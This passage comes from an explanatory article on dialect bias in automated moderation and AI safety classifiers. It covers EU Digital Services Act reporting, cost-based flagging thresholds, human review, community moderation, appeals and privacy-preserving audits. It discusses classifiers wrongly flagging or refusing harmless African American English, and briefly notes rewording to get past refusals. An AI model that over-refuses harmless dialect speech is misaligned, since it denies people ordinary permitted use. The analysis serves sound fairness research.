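York and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF recommends that automated systems assist human moderators rather than replace them, that people decide appeals, and that companies regularly audit their systems for bias. It says the audits should pay particular attention to marginalised communities and to languages with little training data. Speakers of African American English would count as a marginalised community, but EFF doesn't specifically ask for error rates by dialect.

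The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is also preparing guidance. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on how platforms can use language models while protecting free expression and reducing harm. Some of the comments it receives will call for stricter enforcement. CyberWell (2026), which monitors online antisemitism, asked for more attention to context but also criticised inconsistent action against prominent accounts that repeatedly spread hate.

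### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the missing figures. Article 15 requires companies that moderate content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Article 42 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by each official EU language.

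The Act doesn't require a breakdown by dialect, so a platform can report one figure for English that combines AAE, Jamaican English and every other variety. The reports also cover services in the EU, while most AAE speakers live in the United States.

Article 34 is broader and requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination, and to take regional and linguistic aspects into account. A regulator could reasonably expect such an assessment to consider dialect, but the article doesn't require a platform to measure or publish a dialect gap.

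### Choices for operators

Operators can set a different threshold for each kind of harm. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful text, and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, and leaving it has an expected cost of p · M, so flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This justifies a much stricter filter for weapons than for insults. The threshold should also depend on what happens after a flag, since losing an account harms a user far more than having to rephrase a question.

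The rule depends on p being accurate. If a classifier overestimates the probability of harm in AAE, it wrongly flags more posts by AAE speakers, and lowering the threshold usually widens the dialect gap. Raising the threshold shifts some of the harm to the targets of abuse, who may also speak AAE. Meta's reliance on user reports for milder violations has a similar effect, because someone has to see the abuse and report it before Meta acts.

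Human review can undo false flags without lowering recall, but the workload depends on the stage at which it happens. For every million exchanges, Anthropic's newest system sends about 55,000 to a larger classifier and refuses about 500. A team could plausibly check the 500 refusals, but hardly all 55,000 exchanges sent to the larger classifier. Checking even the refusals would mean reading private chats while users waited, so human review suits public posts better. It also costs money, and EFF notes that reviewers often do disturbing work for little pay.

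Reviewers need to understand the dialect too, and one approach is to let the community moderate itself. Blacksky, which Rudy Fraser founded for Black users on the open network behind Bluesky, runs its own moderation service with moderators from that community. They are more likely to recognise reclaimed words and in-group jokes, and to catch anti-Black abuse that a general filter misses. However, the community has to find and support those moderators, and their decisions don't correct filters on other platforms. The moderators can also make mistakes, so Blacksky would need to measure its errors like any other operator.

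Appeals make wrongly flagged users do more of the work of correcting errors. If a platform removes harmless AAE posts three times as often as harmless SAE posts, AAE speakers have to file three times as many appeals per post to get the same share restored. Many people won't appeal, so appeals are an unreliable measure of errors. Meta also restores some posts after finding mistakes itself, but a company that doesn't look for dialect errors will probably find few of them. Chatbot users can often get around a refusal by rewording their question, but for a dialect speaker that may mean switching to standard English.

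Reporting errors by dialect would show how hardening a classifier affects dialect speakers. The operator would have to pay for the labelling and might get bad publicity, while the benefits would go mainly to dialect speakers. Publishing recall by dialect could also show evaders which dialect to use. Publishing only the false positive rate would reveal less, and an operator could share the recall figures privately with auditors or regulators.

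### The privacy objection

To calculate an FPR by dialect from ordinary posts, a platform has to estimate the dialect of the posts it left up as well as those it removed. For AAE, that amounts to guessing which users are likely to be Black. A company could use the same scores for advertising, or a government could demand them. The guesses would also often be wrong, as the limits of Blodgett and colleagues' model suggest.

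EU data protection law places special restrictions on data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, so a platform there would need a strong legal basis for storing such scores. The objection is stronger for a filter that treats AAE differently as it runs, like the ensemble with a separate AAE classifier, because it has to infer the dialect of each post it might remove.

An audit can collect much less data. The operator could score a random sample of posts for dialect without account names, calculate the error rates and then delete the dialect scores. It could instead recruit volunteers who describe their own dialect and agree to share their posts, though volunteers may write differently from other users. Or it could pay AAE speakers to write messages for a paired audit. This requires no guesses about users, but it will miss any kind of false positive that the writers don't think to test.
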